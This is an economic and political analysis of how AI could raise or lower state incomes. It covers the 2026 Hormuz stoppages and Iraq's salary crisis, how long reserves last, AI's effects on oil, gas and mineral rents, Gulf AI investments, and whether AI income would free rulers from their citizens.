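If AI were destroying the value of oil, an exporter might consider attacking AI development itself. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) study the related question of whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, could lead a state to attack a rival. They identify conditions that raise or lower the pressure for preventive war and apply them to three scenarios. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

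A petrostate outside the AI race has no monopoly to preserve, and to protect its income it would have to stop research in every country that could produce a good substitute for oil. A successful strike on a data centre would not stop factories from using a battery design they already had. The main AI developers are in the United States and China, and an open attack on either country could bring down the attacker's government much sooner than falling oil demand would.

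Covert sabotage is more plausible, since the victim might not know whom to punish. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the strategist Karl Mueller describes three ways to discourage attacks on AI development: protecting the facilities, threatening retaliation, and offering rewards for restraint. Rewards might especially suit a declining exporter, because it needs income more than it needs AI to fail. The states leading in AI could offer investment or a share of the gains, although the exporter would have to trust them to keep paying once it could no longer harm them.

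Some exporters are also becoming targets. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its war with the United States. Gulf monarchies that invest in AI to replace oil income will have new facilities to defend. They will also have a stake in a technology that could reduce the value of their oil.

Russia fits the theory of preventive attack better than other exporters do because AI could threaten its nuclear deterrent as well as its income. The political scientist James Fearon, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would let any state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. Mueller responds to this kind of reassurance by arguing that leaders act on their beliefs, even mistaken ones. A Russian government that expected to lose both its oil revenue and its deterrent might see little to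 gain by waiting. But fear of a disarming strike could drive it to attack even if its oil were selling well.

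## Export stoppages in the Gulf in 2026 and how long reserves last

War can cause a loss of income as well as result from one. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and on 4 March Iran declared the Strait of Hormuz closed. The strait is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade had passed through it. By mid-April the Gulf's oil output had fallen by about 13 million barrels a day, according to the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026).

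A ceasefire in April did not reopen the strait. Iran and the United States signed an interim agreement on 17 June, and ships began to return. MarineLink's *Oil Shipments Through Hormuz Pick Up on Back End of Ceasefire* (2026) reports 25 crossings the next day, compared with about 120 a day before the war. The truce collapsed on 8 July, but oil exports recovered strongly from August even though Iran kept attacking tankers.

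Some exporters lost most of their income within weeks, which almost never happens in peacetime. Their experience shows how quickly a government has trouble paying people when it can't sell its oil.

### Iraq month by month

Iraq ships most of its oil from terminals near Basra, at the head of the Gulf. The table combines oil ministry figures, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Iraq struggles to pay public salaries as Strait of Hormuz crisis deepens*, with estimates from The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Energy Challenges Amid the Hormuz Crisis* and the trade publication Iraq Oil Report. Where a source gives only a daily rate, the monthly figure is that rate times the number of days in the month.

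| Month in 2026 | Oil exports, million barrels | Oil revenue |
|---|---|---|
| February | 100 | $6.8 billion |
| March | under 31 (Basra only) | – |
| May | about 32 | – |
| June | about 32 | about $1.5 billion |
| July | about 40 (Basra only) | – |
| September | 86 | over $7 billion |
| October | 108 | $8.6 billion |

The figures for the worst months are rough. The oil minister gave a figure of 200,000 barrels a day for May, but the 32 million barrels in the table works out to about a million a day. He may have meant the rate on a particularly bad day.

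Iraq's revenue fell further than its exports because it also earned less per barrel. The price it received fell from $68 in February to about $47 in June, although the war had pushed up world prices. Few shipowners would send a tanker to Basra, so Iraq had to offer buyers discounts to make up for the risk. The Jerusalem Post reports discounts of more than $30 a barrel in May, $14 to $19 in July and nearly $30 again in August. On exports of 32 million barrels a month, a $30 discount costs Iraq almost $1 billion.

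The government spends about $6.5 billion a month on salaries, pensions and welfare, so June's oil revenue covered less than a quarter of that. By early August many public employees had not received their July pay. "We will pay whenever we have cash," a senior finance ministry official said. The ministry was considering paying salaries every 45 days instead of monthly. If each payment stayed the same size, this would cut the yearly pay bill by about a third without announcing a pay cut.

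Politicians also sought help from Iran, which had caused the shortage. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iraq's Government Admits Difficulty Paying Salaries on Time* (2026) reports that they urged Iraqi factions allied with Iran to ask it to exempt Iraqi oil. Iran had already promised an exemption, but its drone boats had attacked two tankers carrying Iraqi fuel in March. Schaer and Adnan's *Due to the Iran War, Iraq is Running out of Money* (2026) reports that protests had started by mid-August.

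By October the government had devalued the currency from 1,300 to 1,500 dinars per dollar. Each dollar of oil revenue then paid for 15 percent more in dinar salaries, but imports became more expensive, and the Washington Institute calls the decision very unpopular. Devaluation reduces what every public employee's salary can buy, so the government does not have to choose whose pay to cut.

In the first nine months of 2026, Iraq's government spent 89.1 trillion dinars and collected 52.8 trillion, according to Arab News' *Iraq's budget deficit surges 346% as oil revenues slump* (2026). It spent 46.1 trillion on pay alone, more than the 38.5 trillion it received from oil. Oil revenue was about 40 trillion dinars lower than in the same months of 2025, or around $31 billion at the old exchange rate. The official estimate of $40–45 billion in losses by July therefore looks high, unless it includes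 losses outside the budget.

### Where Iraq stood in late November

Iraq's oil revenue recovered faster than most observers had expected. In late October the Washington Institute still described the recovery as partial, with official figures of only $4.5–5 billion a month. But *Iraqi oil revenues rebound to pre-war levels* (Van Heuvelen, 2026) had already put September's sales above $7 billion. October's revenue was the highest in more than two years (Van Heuvelen, 2026, *Iraqi oil revenues hit two-year high on October export surge*). Iraq sold slightly fewer barrels a day that month than in February, but at about $79 a barrel.

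Part of the recovery came from new routes. Iraq trucked crude from Basra to a pipeline north to the Turkish port of Ceyhan, and trucked more to Syria. But most exports still went through Hormuz, as Lee reported at the end of November, so another round of fighting could stop them again.

The crisis produced little reform, and devaluation was the main lasting change. Once the money returned, the oil minister said there were no plans to raise the regulated prices of petrol, diesel and kerosene. A government that expects its income to recover has good reason to avoid a fight over subsidies, so Iraq's response to this crisis is weak evidence of how it would respond to a permanent loss.

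No coup followed in Iraq either, and the government that took office in May was still in power. For a few months the country had looked much like the most dangerous case in the models, with a temporary shock, late pay and limited credit. But the government could still borrow at home, and employees could expect to be paid eventually. Several parties and armed groups also share control of the ministries, so a general who seized the palace would not automatically have controlled the oil money. The crisis may also have been too short, since Algeria's worst riots came two years after the oil price collapsed.

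### Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

In April the IMF said the damage to each country depended on attacks on its infrastructure, its reliance on the strait and its access to other routes, according to Zawya's *IMF slashes growth forecast for Middle East*. The table compares the Gulf exporters using IMF growth forecasts, taken from EconoTimes' *IMF Forecasts Double-Digit 2026 GDP Contractions in Four Oil Exporters* (2026), and approximate prewar figures for savings and break-even prices. A government's break-even price is the oil price at which its budget balances.

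| State | Route around the strait | Savings | Break-even price per barrel | Forecast change in GDP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | None | $1 trillion | $80 | −16.7% |
| Iraq | Pipeline to Turkey, trucks | $100 billion | $84 | −16.0% |
| Qatar | None for shipped gas | $500 billion | $45 | −15.6% |
| Bahrain | None of its own | Very little, with large debts | Over $120 | −11.3% |
| Saudi Arabia | Pipeline to the Red Sea, up to 7 million barrels a day | $450 billion in foreign currency, plus a $900 billion fund | $90 | Accounts conflict |
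| United Arab Emirates | Pipeline to Fujairah, up to 1.8 million barrels a day | Over $1.5 trillion, mostly Abu Dhabi's | $50 | Accounts conflict |

A state's break-even price, the oil price it needs to balance its budget, was a poor guide to how badly the stoppages would hurt it. Qatar had the lowest break-even price of the six states but one of the largest expected contractions, because it could hardly ship any gas. Saudi Arabia's break-even price was twice Qatar's, but it could keep exporting through its pipeline.

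The growth forecasts measure output, not government revenue, and assume that the strait would begin to reopen only in March 2027. Exports recovered sooner, so the final figures may be less bad. The World Bank already expected a smaller fall of 12.4 percent for Iraq. For Saudi Arabia, *IMF identifies 6 buffers helping Gulf economies withstand oil shocks* (Arab News, 2026) says the IMF expected growth in 2026, while *The IMF cuts its 2026 growth forecasts across the Gulf* (Clowes, 2026) implies that the IMF had stopped expecting any.

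Kuwait lost the most. Its oil industry was largely paralysed for months, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'No substitute': Kuwait's future tied to Hormuz Strait fate*. The state oil company resumed offering crude for sale during the June truce, but by 6 August exports were at a standstill again (Arab Times' *Straits of Hormuz closure brings Kuwait oil exports to a standstill* (2026)). By then Kuwait was discussing a new pipeline with Saudi Arabia and other neighbours. On 22 November, Al-Anba's *الوطني الاقتصاد الكويتي يتعافى من الضغوط المبدئية المرتبطة بالصراع* (2026) cited the National Bank of Kuwait as saying that several economic indicators were back at or near their pre-war levels.

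Oman, whose main ports lie outside the strait, was hurt least. Sergie (2026), in *Gulf faces economic contraction nearly as acute as COVID shock*, also credits the economic reforms Oman made before the war.

High prices protected the states that could still export. If an exporter loses 30 percent of its volume while the price rises from $68 to $100 a barrel, its oil revenue rises by about 3 percent. If demand falls instead, and price and volume both drop by 30 percent, revenue falls by about half. A second export pipeline would not help Saudi Arabia if demand collapsed, so its experience in 2026 is evidence of almost nothing about how it would cope.

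Exports from the Gulf as a whole averaged 18.4 million barrels a day in October, 26 percent below the pre-war level, according to *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (Schuler, 2026). Crude oil exports were at 82 percent of their pre-war volume, but exports of refined products and liquefied petroleum gas were at only about half. Ship traffic through the Strait of Hormuz was still about 65 percent below normal in November. The price of crude had fallen from a peak of $136 a barrel in October to around $93, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises oil-importing countries, expected a surplus for the rest of the year.

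None of the five ruling families had lost power by late November. The war probably helped them, at least at first, because citizens could blame a foreign attacker for the lost income. It also kept the armed forces busy and gave governments a reason to restrict protest. In a slow market collapse with no enemy to blame, citizens might be less patient with their rulers.

### How to calculate the time that reserves buy

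Reserves are the foreign currency and wealth funds that a government can spend when its income falls. The basic calculation is:

years = usable reserves ÷ (yearly spending − yearly revenue)

Kuwait is a good example of a rich exporter because it has published recent accounts. In the year that ended on 31 March 2026, which included only one month of war, the government spent 23.6 billion dinars and collected 16.5 billion, according to Xinhua's *Kuwait's actual budget deficit widens 13.2 pct in 2025-2026 fiscal year* (2026), leaving a deficit of $23.1 billion. المشيخص (2026), in *بالأرقام.. هرمز يلقي بظلاله على موازنات الخليج*, says the deficit grew by more than 600 percent in a year. Xinhua reports 13.2 percent, probably because it compares the result with the planned deficit, not with the previous year's.

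A $1 trillion fund would cover that deficit for 43 years. The table assumes that all oil income stops while spending continues unchanged, and that oil supplies 90 percent of Kuwait's revenue. Iraq's figures are nine-month accounts scaled up to a full year and converted at the old exchange rate.

| | Kuwait | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $76.8 billion | $91.4 billion |
| Yearly revenue without oil | $5.4 billion | $14.7 billion |
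| Gap | $71.4 billion | $76.7 billion |
| Headline reserves | $1,000 billion | $100 billion |
| Time if all reserves are usable | 14 years | 16 months |
| Reserves usable quickly (assumed) | $150 billion | $50 billion |
| Time with usable reserves only | 2 years | 8 months |

The two gaps are almost the same size, but Kuwait has ten times the reserves and about a ninth of the population. The usable amounts are only illustrations, since neither government publishes one, and could easily be wrong by half in either direction.

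Much of a wealth fund is hard to spend quickly. A government can sell US government bonds in a day, but it may need years to sell an office tower or a stake in a private company at a fair price. If several exporters sold shares at the same time, they would also push down the price of their remaining holdings. The law can be another obstacle. Most of Kuwait's money is in the Future Generations Fund, which the government can't draw on without new legislation. In 2020, when Kuwait was one of the richest countries in the world, the smaller fund that covers its deficits nearly ran out of cash while parliament was blocking new borrowing, and ministers warned that they might be unable to pay salaries.

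Some funds would also lose value for the same reason the government needed the money. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund keeps roughly four fifths of its assets inside the kingdom, including shares in the national oil company. If oil lost its market, those shares would fall just as the government wanted to sell them. Saudi Arabia's foreign currency reserves are a better guide than the fund's size to what the government could spend in the first year or two. In the United Arab Emirates, most of the money belongs to Abu Dhabi, and the other emirates would have to ask for help.

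Iraq's reserves are limited in a different way. They belong to the central bank, which needs them to support the dinar and pay for imports. The finance ministry can't simply spend them on salaries, so it borrows dinars from banks. The people it pays spend part of that money on imports, which drains the dollar reserves indirectly. A government can therefore run out of cash while its central bank still has plenty of dollars, which probably explains why Iraq paid salaries late after five months, sooner than even the cautious figure in the table.

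The calculation also leaves out investment income. If Kuwait's whole fund earned 4 percent a year, it would last about 21 years instead of 14. But much of a petrostate's non-oil revenue comes from businesses that depend on government spending, so that revenue would shrink as well.

Break-even prices have a similar flaw because they assume normal export volumes. The IMF put Iraq's at $84 a barrel in 2024, up from $54 in 2020. At that price, exports of 100 million barrels a month would bring in $8.4 billion. In June, when Iraq exported 32 million barrels, it would have needed more than $260 a barrel to raise the same amount.

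### What governments did as the money ran short

Iraq's responses overlapped, but they came in roughly this order:

1. It cut its price to attract buyers and looked for other routes.
2. It borrowed at home. Iraq Business News put the government's domestic debt at $74 billion in May.
3. It paid salaries late, from the end of July.
4. It devalued the currency, by October.

Iraq's government began with measures that few voters would notice, then spread the loss across millions of people. It did not announce mass dismissals or raise fuel prices. Selectorate theory would predict that a ruler with a small coalition cuts ordinary employees' pay first and pays officers in full. The published accounts do not show whether soldiers and militias were paid sooner than teachers, so it is unclear whether Iraq fits this prediction.

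The richer states had savings and credit to draw on. Kuwait could borrow because its ruler had suspended parliament in 2024 and issued a decree the next year allowing up to 30 billion dinars of debt, about $97 billion. That amount would cover the full gap for around 16 months. In September, Al Majalla's *أزمة هرمز تكشف هشاشة الاقتصاد الكويتي* described the loss of revenue and the turn to borrowing as a test of the country's economic model.

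Gulf governments then had to decide which projects to keep. *Future Gulf Economic Resilience in Energy, Infrastructure, and Influence*, written in September for AGSI, a Washington research institute, separates essential spending from projects that governments could reduce. Essential spending includes pipelines, oil storage abroad, gas and AI. MEED's *Oil surplus to test government spending in the Gulf* (2026) forecast that weaker oil prices and higher borrowing costs would put more pressure on budgets for oil and gas production.

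Building pipelines is a sensible response to a blockade but a poor one to falling demand. An exporter that mistook falling demand for a transport problem would spend its savings on new ways to deliver oil that fewer people wanted to buy. Chile's government made a similar mistake when it borrowed against nitrate income that was about to disappear. The 2026 crisis could make this mistake more likely, because it led Gulf officials to see transport as their main problem, while high prices gave importers another reason to use less oil.

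### Lenders, allies and a loss with no end

Outside help can make reserves last longer. Turkey signed a one-year arrangement with Iraq that allows up to 750,000 barrels a day through its pipeline, about a fifth of what Iraq exported in February. A foreign central bank can offer a swap line, lending dollars in exchange for local currency and reversing the trade later. The IMF can also lend, usually on condition that the borrower cuts spending. But importing countries put their own needs first. The IEA's members planned to release another 71 million barrels from their emergency stocks by the end of February 2027, which helps drivers but lowers the price that exporters receive.

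Gulf states have also rescued one another. In 2018 Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates promised Bahrain $10 billion when investors began to doubt that it could pay its debts. In 2026 Kuwait lost its own exports, so one of the three was in trouble at the same time as Bahrain.

Military protectors matter as much as lenders. The United States had promised for decades to keep Gulf oil moving, but AGSI reports that Gulf officials now openly discuss the limits of American protection.

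Lenders could be generous in 2026 because they expected repayment. The IMF forecast that Gulf economies would shrink by 4.8 percent in 2026 and recover sharply in 2027 if the fighting ended (Nagraj, *IMF forecasts 4.8% Gulf economic contraction in 2026*, 2026). It forecast 7.9 percent growth for Saudi Arabia in 2027 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *IMF Forecasts Saudi Economy to Grow 7.9% in 2027*, 2026). But the IMF warned in April that a long war would erode governments' limited room to spend (*Regional Economic Outlook Update*, 2026).

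A government can reasonably spend its savings to keep everyone's pay unchanged during a temporary loss of income, but after a permanent loss this policy wastes the time the savings give it to adjust. If Kuwait lost all its oil income and immediately cut spending by about 40 percent, it could cover the rest indefinitely with its remaining revenue and a 4 percent return on its fund. If it waited five years, it would have to cut spending by half. Iraq would have to cut spending by about 80 percent at once, which no government could do and still pay its army and civil service.

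## Projections of which state incomes AI would lower and which it would raise

A government should cut its spending early only if its income will disappear, and AI would not lower every state's income. AI could make oil cheaper to produce and easier to replace, but it could also make the world economy grow faster and burn more fuel. Owners of copper, natural gas or chip factories might earn more than they do now.

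### How AI could lower oil income

Oil exporters would lose most if AI helped researchers invent better substitutes. The IEA found in 2025 that AI could speed up innovation in batteries and solar panels, Macao News reported. The IEA has also written that AI and robots together could make batteries and solar panels cheaper to manufacture. Batteries matter more to oil exporters than solar panels do, because most oil goes into transport and very little into power stations.

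A better battery also limits how far the oil price can recover after a slump. Suppose an electric car costs as much to own as a petrol car when oil is at $60 a barrel. Any price above $60 pushes drivers towards electric cars, so over time $60 becomes a rough ceiling. If a new battery lowers that ceiling to $40, exporters lose the years of high prices that used to make up for slumps.

AI can also reduce the fuel that existing machines burn. Altiorem's *Energy and AI* puts the savings at 2 to 10 percent when AI helps people drive more economically, and the IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* estimates that wide adoption could save 8 percent of the energy used in parts of industry. Some of the savings from driving would be lost because cheaper driving encourages people to drive more.

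Oil companies are using AI too. UGcenter reports that, before the current AI boom, the IEA estimated that digital tools could cut the cost of producing oil and gas by 10 to 20 percent and add about 5 percent to the resources that companies can extract. Abu Dhabi's national oil company, ADNOC, says AI can cut operating and maintenance costs by 10 to 30 percent, although it has an incentive to present itself as efficient. An expert interviewed for *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, compares the effect to fracking, which opened up oil that companies could not reach before. Cheap oil slows the switch to alternatives. Cheaper extraction therefore increases the amount of oil the world buys, while better batteries reduce it, but both lower the price.

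### Goldman Sachs's estimate and later work

In September 2024, Goldman Sachs expected AI to take about $5 a barrel off the oil price over the next decade by lowering costs and to add about $2 by raising demand, the Cyprus Mail reported. The $5 is the expected drop in the price at which companies find it worthwhile to drill the most expensive barrels that buyers need. Goldman assumed that oil producers would become 25 percent more productive, as early adopters of AI had.

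Goldman also estimated that AI could cut the cost of a new US shale well by about 30 percent. Companies leave most of the oil in shale rock underground. If AI raised the share they recover by 10 to 20 percent, reserves would grow by 10 to 30 billion barrels. Goldman expected US shale output to peak later as a result (Wethe, 2024, *AI to dampen oil prices over next decade*). OPEC and its allies would then have to wait longer to use the wells they had been holding back.

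A net loss of $3 a barrel, about 4 percent of the roughly $74 price at the time, would not bring down a government. Iraq exports roughly 100 million barrels in a normal month, so it would lose $3.6 billion a year, about half of what its government spends each month on salaries, pensions and welfare. Wars move the price much more. In November 2026 Goldman expected oil to average $88 in 2027, or $130 if the Gulf's output remained disrupted, according to MarketWatch's *How oil prices could average $130 per barrel next year* (2026).

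Goldman's estimate is small partly because its analysts treated AI as one more step in decades of drilling improvements, and they were writing when AI systems could do far less than they can now. Their two published figures weigh cheaper drilling against extra demand. They leave out the case that would threaten a petrostate, in which AI helps invent a battery that eliminates most demand for oil.

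Later work supports Goldman's view that AI will add to supply. *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution* (Martin, 2026) reports on a peer-reviewed study which found that AI-driven productivity gains at fossil fuel companies would raise global emissions by nearly 5 percent. Emissions are a poor guide to exporters' earnings, because exporters can sell more oil and still make less money. If every exporter sold 5 percent more oil at $69 a barrel instead of $74, a country with costs of $10 a barrel would lose about 3 percent of its rent. A country with costs of $50 a barrel would lose about 17 percent, unless AI also lowered its costs.

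These gains may also come slowly. A 2026 IEA report found that the energy industry's use of AI was still slow and fragmented, according to Eco-Business's *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

### Why cheap producers outlast expensive ones

When demand falls, the oil that costs most to produce leaves the market first. In the example below, four groups of producers can each sell 10 million barrels a day. Buyers at first want all 40 million, so the price has to cover the $70 cost of producing the most expensive barrels. Demand then halves, and the price drops to $30.

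| Cost per barrel | Daily rent at $70 | Daily rent at $30 | Sales after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $600 million | $200 million | 10 million barrels |
| $30 | $400 million | None | 10 million barrels |
| $50 | $200 million | None | None |
| $70 | None | None | None |

The producers with the lowest costs increase their share of the market from a quarter to half but lose two thirds of their income. If they could pump 15 million barrels a day and take sales from the next group, they would still lose half of their income. The group with costs of $30 keeps selling but has nothing left for the treasury.

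In practice, companies keep pumping from existing wells as long as the price covers the running costs, so high-cost producers would cut output over some years. The lowest-cost producers might also agree to sell less to keep the price up.

Low production costs protect a country's oil industry better than its government's budget. Iraq is one of the cheapest producers in the world, so its fields would probably outlast most others, but it needed an oil price of $84 a barrel to balance its budget in 2024. If prices fell below that, the government could be unable to pay its employees even if Iraq gained customers.

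### Growth, machines and scarce resources

Faster economic growth would help oil exporters. If AI doubled the size of the world economy, oil sales would fall only if oil use per dollar of output dropped by more than half. If the boom came before substitutes for oil, exporters would grow richer for a while, much as growing demand for fertiliser kept Chile's nitrate sales high until 1929.

*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) makes two opposite predictions about resource exporters. It first considers AI that saves natural resources. In the model, producers use skilled labour for some tasks and natural resources for others, and a new technology moves some tasks from resources to labour. World output rises, but the exporters' share of it falls.

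Suppose that resources earn 5 percent of world output and the new technology reduces this to 4 percent. Exporters have lost a fifth of their share, so world output would have to grow by a quarter to leave them no worse off. In the model, a small innovation of this kind makes the exporter poorer whenever

N ÷ L > e^(−1/s)

where N is the world's supply of natural resources, L is its supply of skilled labour and s is the share of output that resources earn. The units are such that producers adopt the technology only when N ÷ L is below 1. If resources earn half of all output, exporters gain only when N ÷ L is below about 0.14. If resources earn 5 percent, the limit is so close to zero that exporters practically always lose. Korinek and Stiglitz give oil exporters that rely on their sales to buy food as an example of countries that could suffer badly.

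The model also covers AI that replaces workers. If machines can do everything that people do, wages can't rise above the cost of using a machine instead. Investors keep building machines until the return on them falls to its normal level. Natural resources are the only thing in the model whose supply is fixed, so their owners end up with all the gains from productivity growth.

Which prediction applies to oil depends on whether machines can replace it. Korinek and Stiglitz also show that when machines can fully replace natural resources, the long-run gains go to workers instead. Solar panels, batteries and electric motors can replace oil, but making them takes copper, lithium and other minerals. In a highly automated economy, the owners of scarce resources could therefore earn large rents while the owner of an oil field earns very little. Korinek and Stiglitz expect oil exporters to fare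 very differently from exporters of rare earth metals.

Other economists add that a resource keeps earning rent only while it stays scarce. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, list land, space, minerals and sunlight among the things in fixed supply. They expect computer chips to be a bottleneck only in the short term, because companies can build more chip factories. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) shows that even a fixed stock of computing power earns a lasting rent only while demand is enough to use its full capacity.

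### Gas, minerals, canals and technology taxes

The table applies the same reasoning to other kinds of state income. The revenue shares are approximate.

| Income | Likely effect of AI | Share of government revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Gas in Qatar | Up at first | Most of it, together with oil |
| Minerals in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | Up for copper, uncertain for cobalt | About a third |
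| Diamonds in Botswana | Down | About a third before the recent slump |
| Suez Canal tolls in Egypt | Unclear | Less than a tenth |
| Taxes on chipmaking in Taiwan | Up while chips are scarce | Perhaps a tenth from the largest chipmaker |
| Company taxes in Ireland | Up, unless tax rules change | More than a quarter |

Gas gains more than oil from AI's demand for electricity. Power used by AI-focused data centres grew by 50 percent in 2025, Eco-Business reports. Saudi Arabia's energy minister pointed to this demand when he opened a 2025 OPEC meeting, according to S&P Global, but power stations burn little oil. In one forecast, the world's AI data centres grow from 44 to 156 gigawatts by 2030. If gas plants supplied all the extra power around the clock, they would burn only about 4 percent as much gas as the world does now. Most AI computing is in the United States, which has its own gas,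 so Qatar would benefit mainly if American companies had less left to export.

The same research that threatens oil income also threatens income from minerals. Congo supplies most of the world's cobalt, which carmakers once needed for nearly all electric car batteries. Many now use iron-based batteries that contain no cobalt. AI could find more such replacements, and a mineral in demand for one battery design may not be needed for the next. Copper income is safer because copper has few good substitutes in wiring.

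Botswana is already losing income to a new technology. Lab-grown diamonds, which are chemically the same as mined ones, have combined with weak demand for jewellery to push diamond prices down sharply. In October 2024 voters removed the party that had governed Botswana since independence in 1966, and it handed over power peacefully. Unemployment and corruption also counted against the party. Botswana had held regular elections for decades, so the peaceful handover is more encouraging for democracies than for the average petrostate.

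The Suez Canal can charge a ship no more than the ship saves by not going around Africa. Crewless ships or cheaper fuel would reduce that saving and therefore the maximum toll. Lower oil demand would mean fewer tankers, but faster economic growth would bring more cargo. If toll income fell, the loss of dollars would hurt Egypt's government more than the loss of budget revenue, because the country needs dollars to pay for imports.

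Of the states in the table, only Qatar depends on a single source of income. Congo's mining income also matters to its rulers, because they can hand out licences and contracts as patronage. Taiwan and Ireland collect large sums from technology companies, but voters can replace their governments, so a loss of revenue would probably lead to higher taxes and a lost election. Ireland's income is more fragile than Taiwan's, since a few foreign companies pay around half of its company tax and could report their profits elsewhere.

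### Replacing oil income with AI income in the Gulf

Some Gulf rulers hope to replace their oil rent with income from AI. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, describes their main commitments as of spring 2026:

- Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX aims to build a portfolio worth $100 billion. The emirate also plans a 5-gigawatt campus of data centres, with the first 0.2 gigawatts due in 2026.
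- Saudi Arabia's state AI company, HUMAIN, is to build much of a planned 6.6 gigawatts of data centres within a decade. The kingdom paid $3 billion for 1.2 percent of the AI company xAI.
- Qatar has a $20 billion joint venture with an investment fund run by Brookfield, a Canadian company.

Kuwait, which lost more of its oil income in 2026 than its neighbours did, has done much less and had no national AI strategy until 2024.

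Shares in AI companies are a sensible hedge because they should rise in value if AI succeeds, which is when oil might lose its market. Qatar, Oman and Abu Dhabi invested in xAI in 2024 at a fifth of its early 2026 valuation. But the Gulf's holdings are too small to replace oil revenue. Alexander puts its combined stakes in the major AI companies at tens of billions of dollars. If MGX reached $100 billion and earned 4 percent a year, it would bring in $4 billion annually, about a twelfth of what Kuwait's government collected from oil in its last financial year. Replacing all of Kuwait's oil revenue at that rate would take about $1.2 trillion.

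Data centres earn rent only if the Gulf has something that other places lack. Its main advantage is cheap electricity, and one new Saudi solar plant will produce power for 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a 1-gigawatt data centre running all year paid 5 cents less per kilowatt-hour than a competitor abroad, it would save about $440 million. At that rate, the Abu Dhabi and Saudi plans together would yield about $5 billion a year in rent. They would cost at least $116 billion to build, based on Alexander's low-end estimate of $10–20 billion per gigawatt. Gulf data centres also use about 15 percent more power than the world average because of the heat.

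The rulers would also depend on the United States. American officials have to license exports of the most advanced chips, and they granted the first licences for Abu Dhabi's AI company G42 and for HUMAIN only in November 2025. The agreements require American companies to operate the data centres that use the chips. G42 had already removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and sold its shares in Chinese firms to win American trust.

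*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares arrangements of this kind to the terms on which Western companies produced Middle Eastern oil in the twentieth century. Gulf governments eventually took over their oil industries and kept nearly all the profits. They could seize a data centre too, but its chips would be out of date within a few years, and they would need the same foreign companies to supply new ones.

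Gulf data centres are also vulnerable to attack. In 2026, Iranian attacks disrupted two of the three groups of data centres that Amazon runs in the United Arab Emirates, and Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East. Even so, Alexander found no announced cancellations of Gulf AI projects, and MGX joined a new investment in OpenAI three weeks into the war.

If the Gulf monarchies succeeded in earning income from data centres, their political systems would stay much the same. Data centres need few workers, so the income would go to the state and the ruling family's funds, as oil income does now, and the ruler could keep handing it out as patronage. Foreigners hold 78 to 99 percent of private-sector jobs in these countries, so they would lose most of the private jobs that AI replaced. AI threatens citizens' jobs more in government offices, but the state created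 many of those jobs to win support and could keep paying for them after AI had taken over the work.

### Whether AI income would free governments from their citizens

In *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine fear that AI will make ordinary countries resemble rentier states. They argue that governments invest in schools, courts and roads largely because productive citizens pay taxes. If AI does most of the work, they expect governments to collect their revenue from AI companies and have less reason to care whether people are healthy or educated. They expect this to be worse than the resource curse, because oil runs out and AI keeps improving.

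*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments also need people to serve as soldiers and police, who can limit a ruler's power by refusing orders or siding with a crowd. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove that limit without anyone planning to seize power, because governments might adopt the technology simply to keep up with rival states. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) also explores how AI could break democratic institutions, but calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome with very serious effects.

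The main objection is that rentier states differ greatly in how they treat their citizens. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head, slightly above $8,000 a year, and a single autocrat ruled each country for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine discuss at length, attribute such differences to the threats that rulers face, arguing that rulers who feared a revolt built welfare states even though they did not need their citizens' taxes.

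Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can take back concessions made under threat, and that AI would let governments detect and crush revolts. This is reasonable, but it makes their argument depend more on automated repression than on AI income. Rulers with plenty of oil money have always needed people to guard them. Until machines can replace those people, a government living on AI revenue would still have to keep its officers loyal, and probably much of the public too.

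Unlike oil fields, AI companies could also bargain with a government, for example by moving their profits abroad or threatening to withdraw a service that the army relies on. A government that no longer needed its citizens might therefore come to depend on a few companies. The ruler of a declining petrostate would be in a particularly weak position, since he would have to buy surveillance systems and autonomous weapons from foreign suppliers who could stop maintaining them.

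A petrostate that loses its oil income would normally have to start taxing its people, and AI could make this harder as well. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work:

maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much people reduce taxable work when taxes rise. If ε is 1 and capital's share grows from 40 to 80 percent, the maximum falls from about 38 to 17 percent of GDP. By the time a government had spent ten years building an income tax, wages might be a much smaller part of the economy.

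Irwin and colleagues propose taxing AI services where customers use them, at a percentage of the price of each token, the small unit of text by which AI companies bill their customers. A country without AI companies of its own could then collect some revenue from AI. The tax would help a rich Gulf state whose businesses use AI heavily more than it would help Iraq or South Sudan, where fewer people and firms can afford AI services.

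## Projections of how fast oil income could fall

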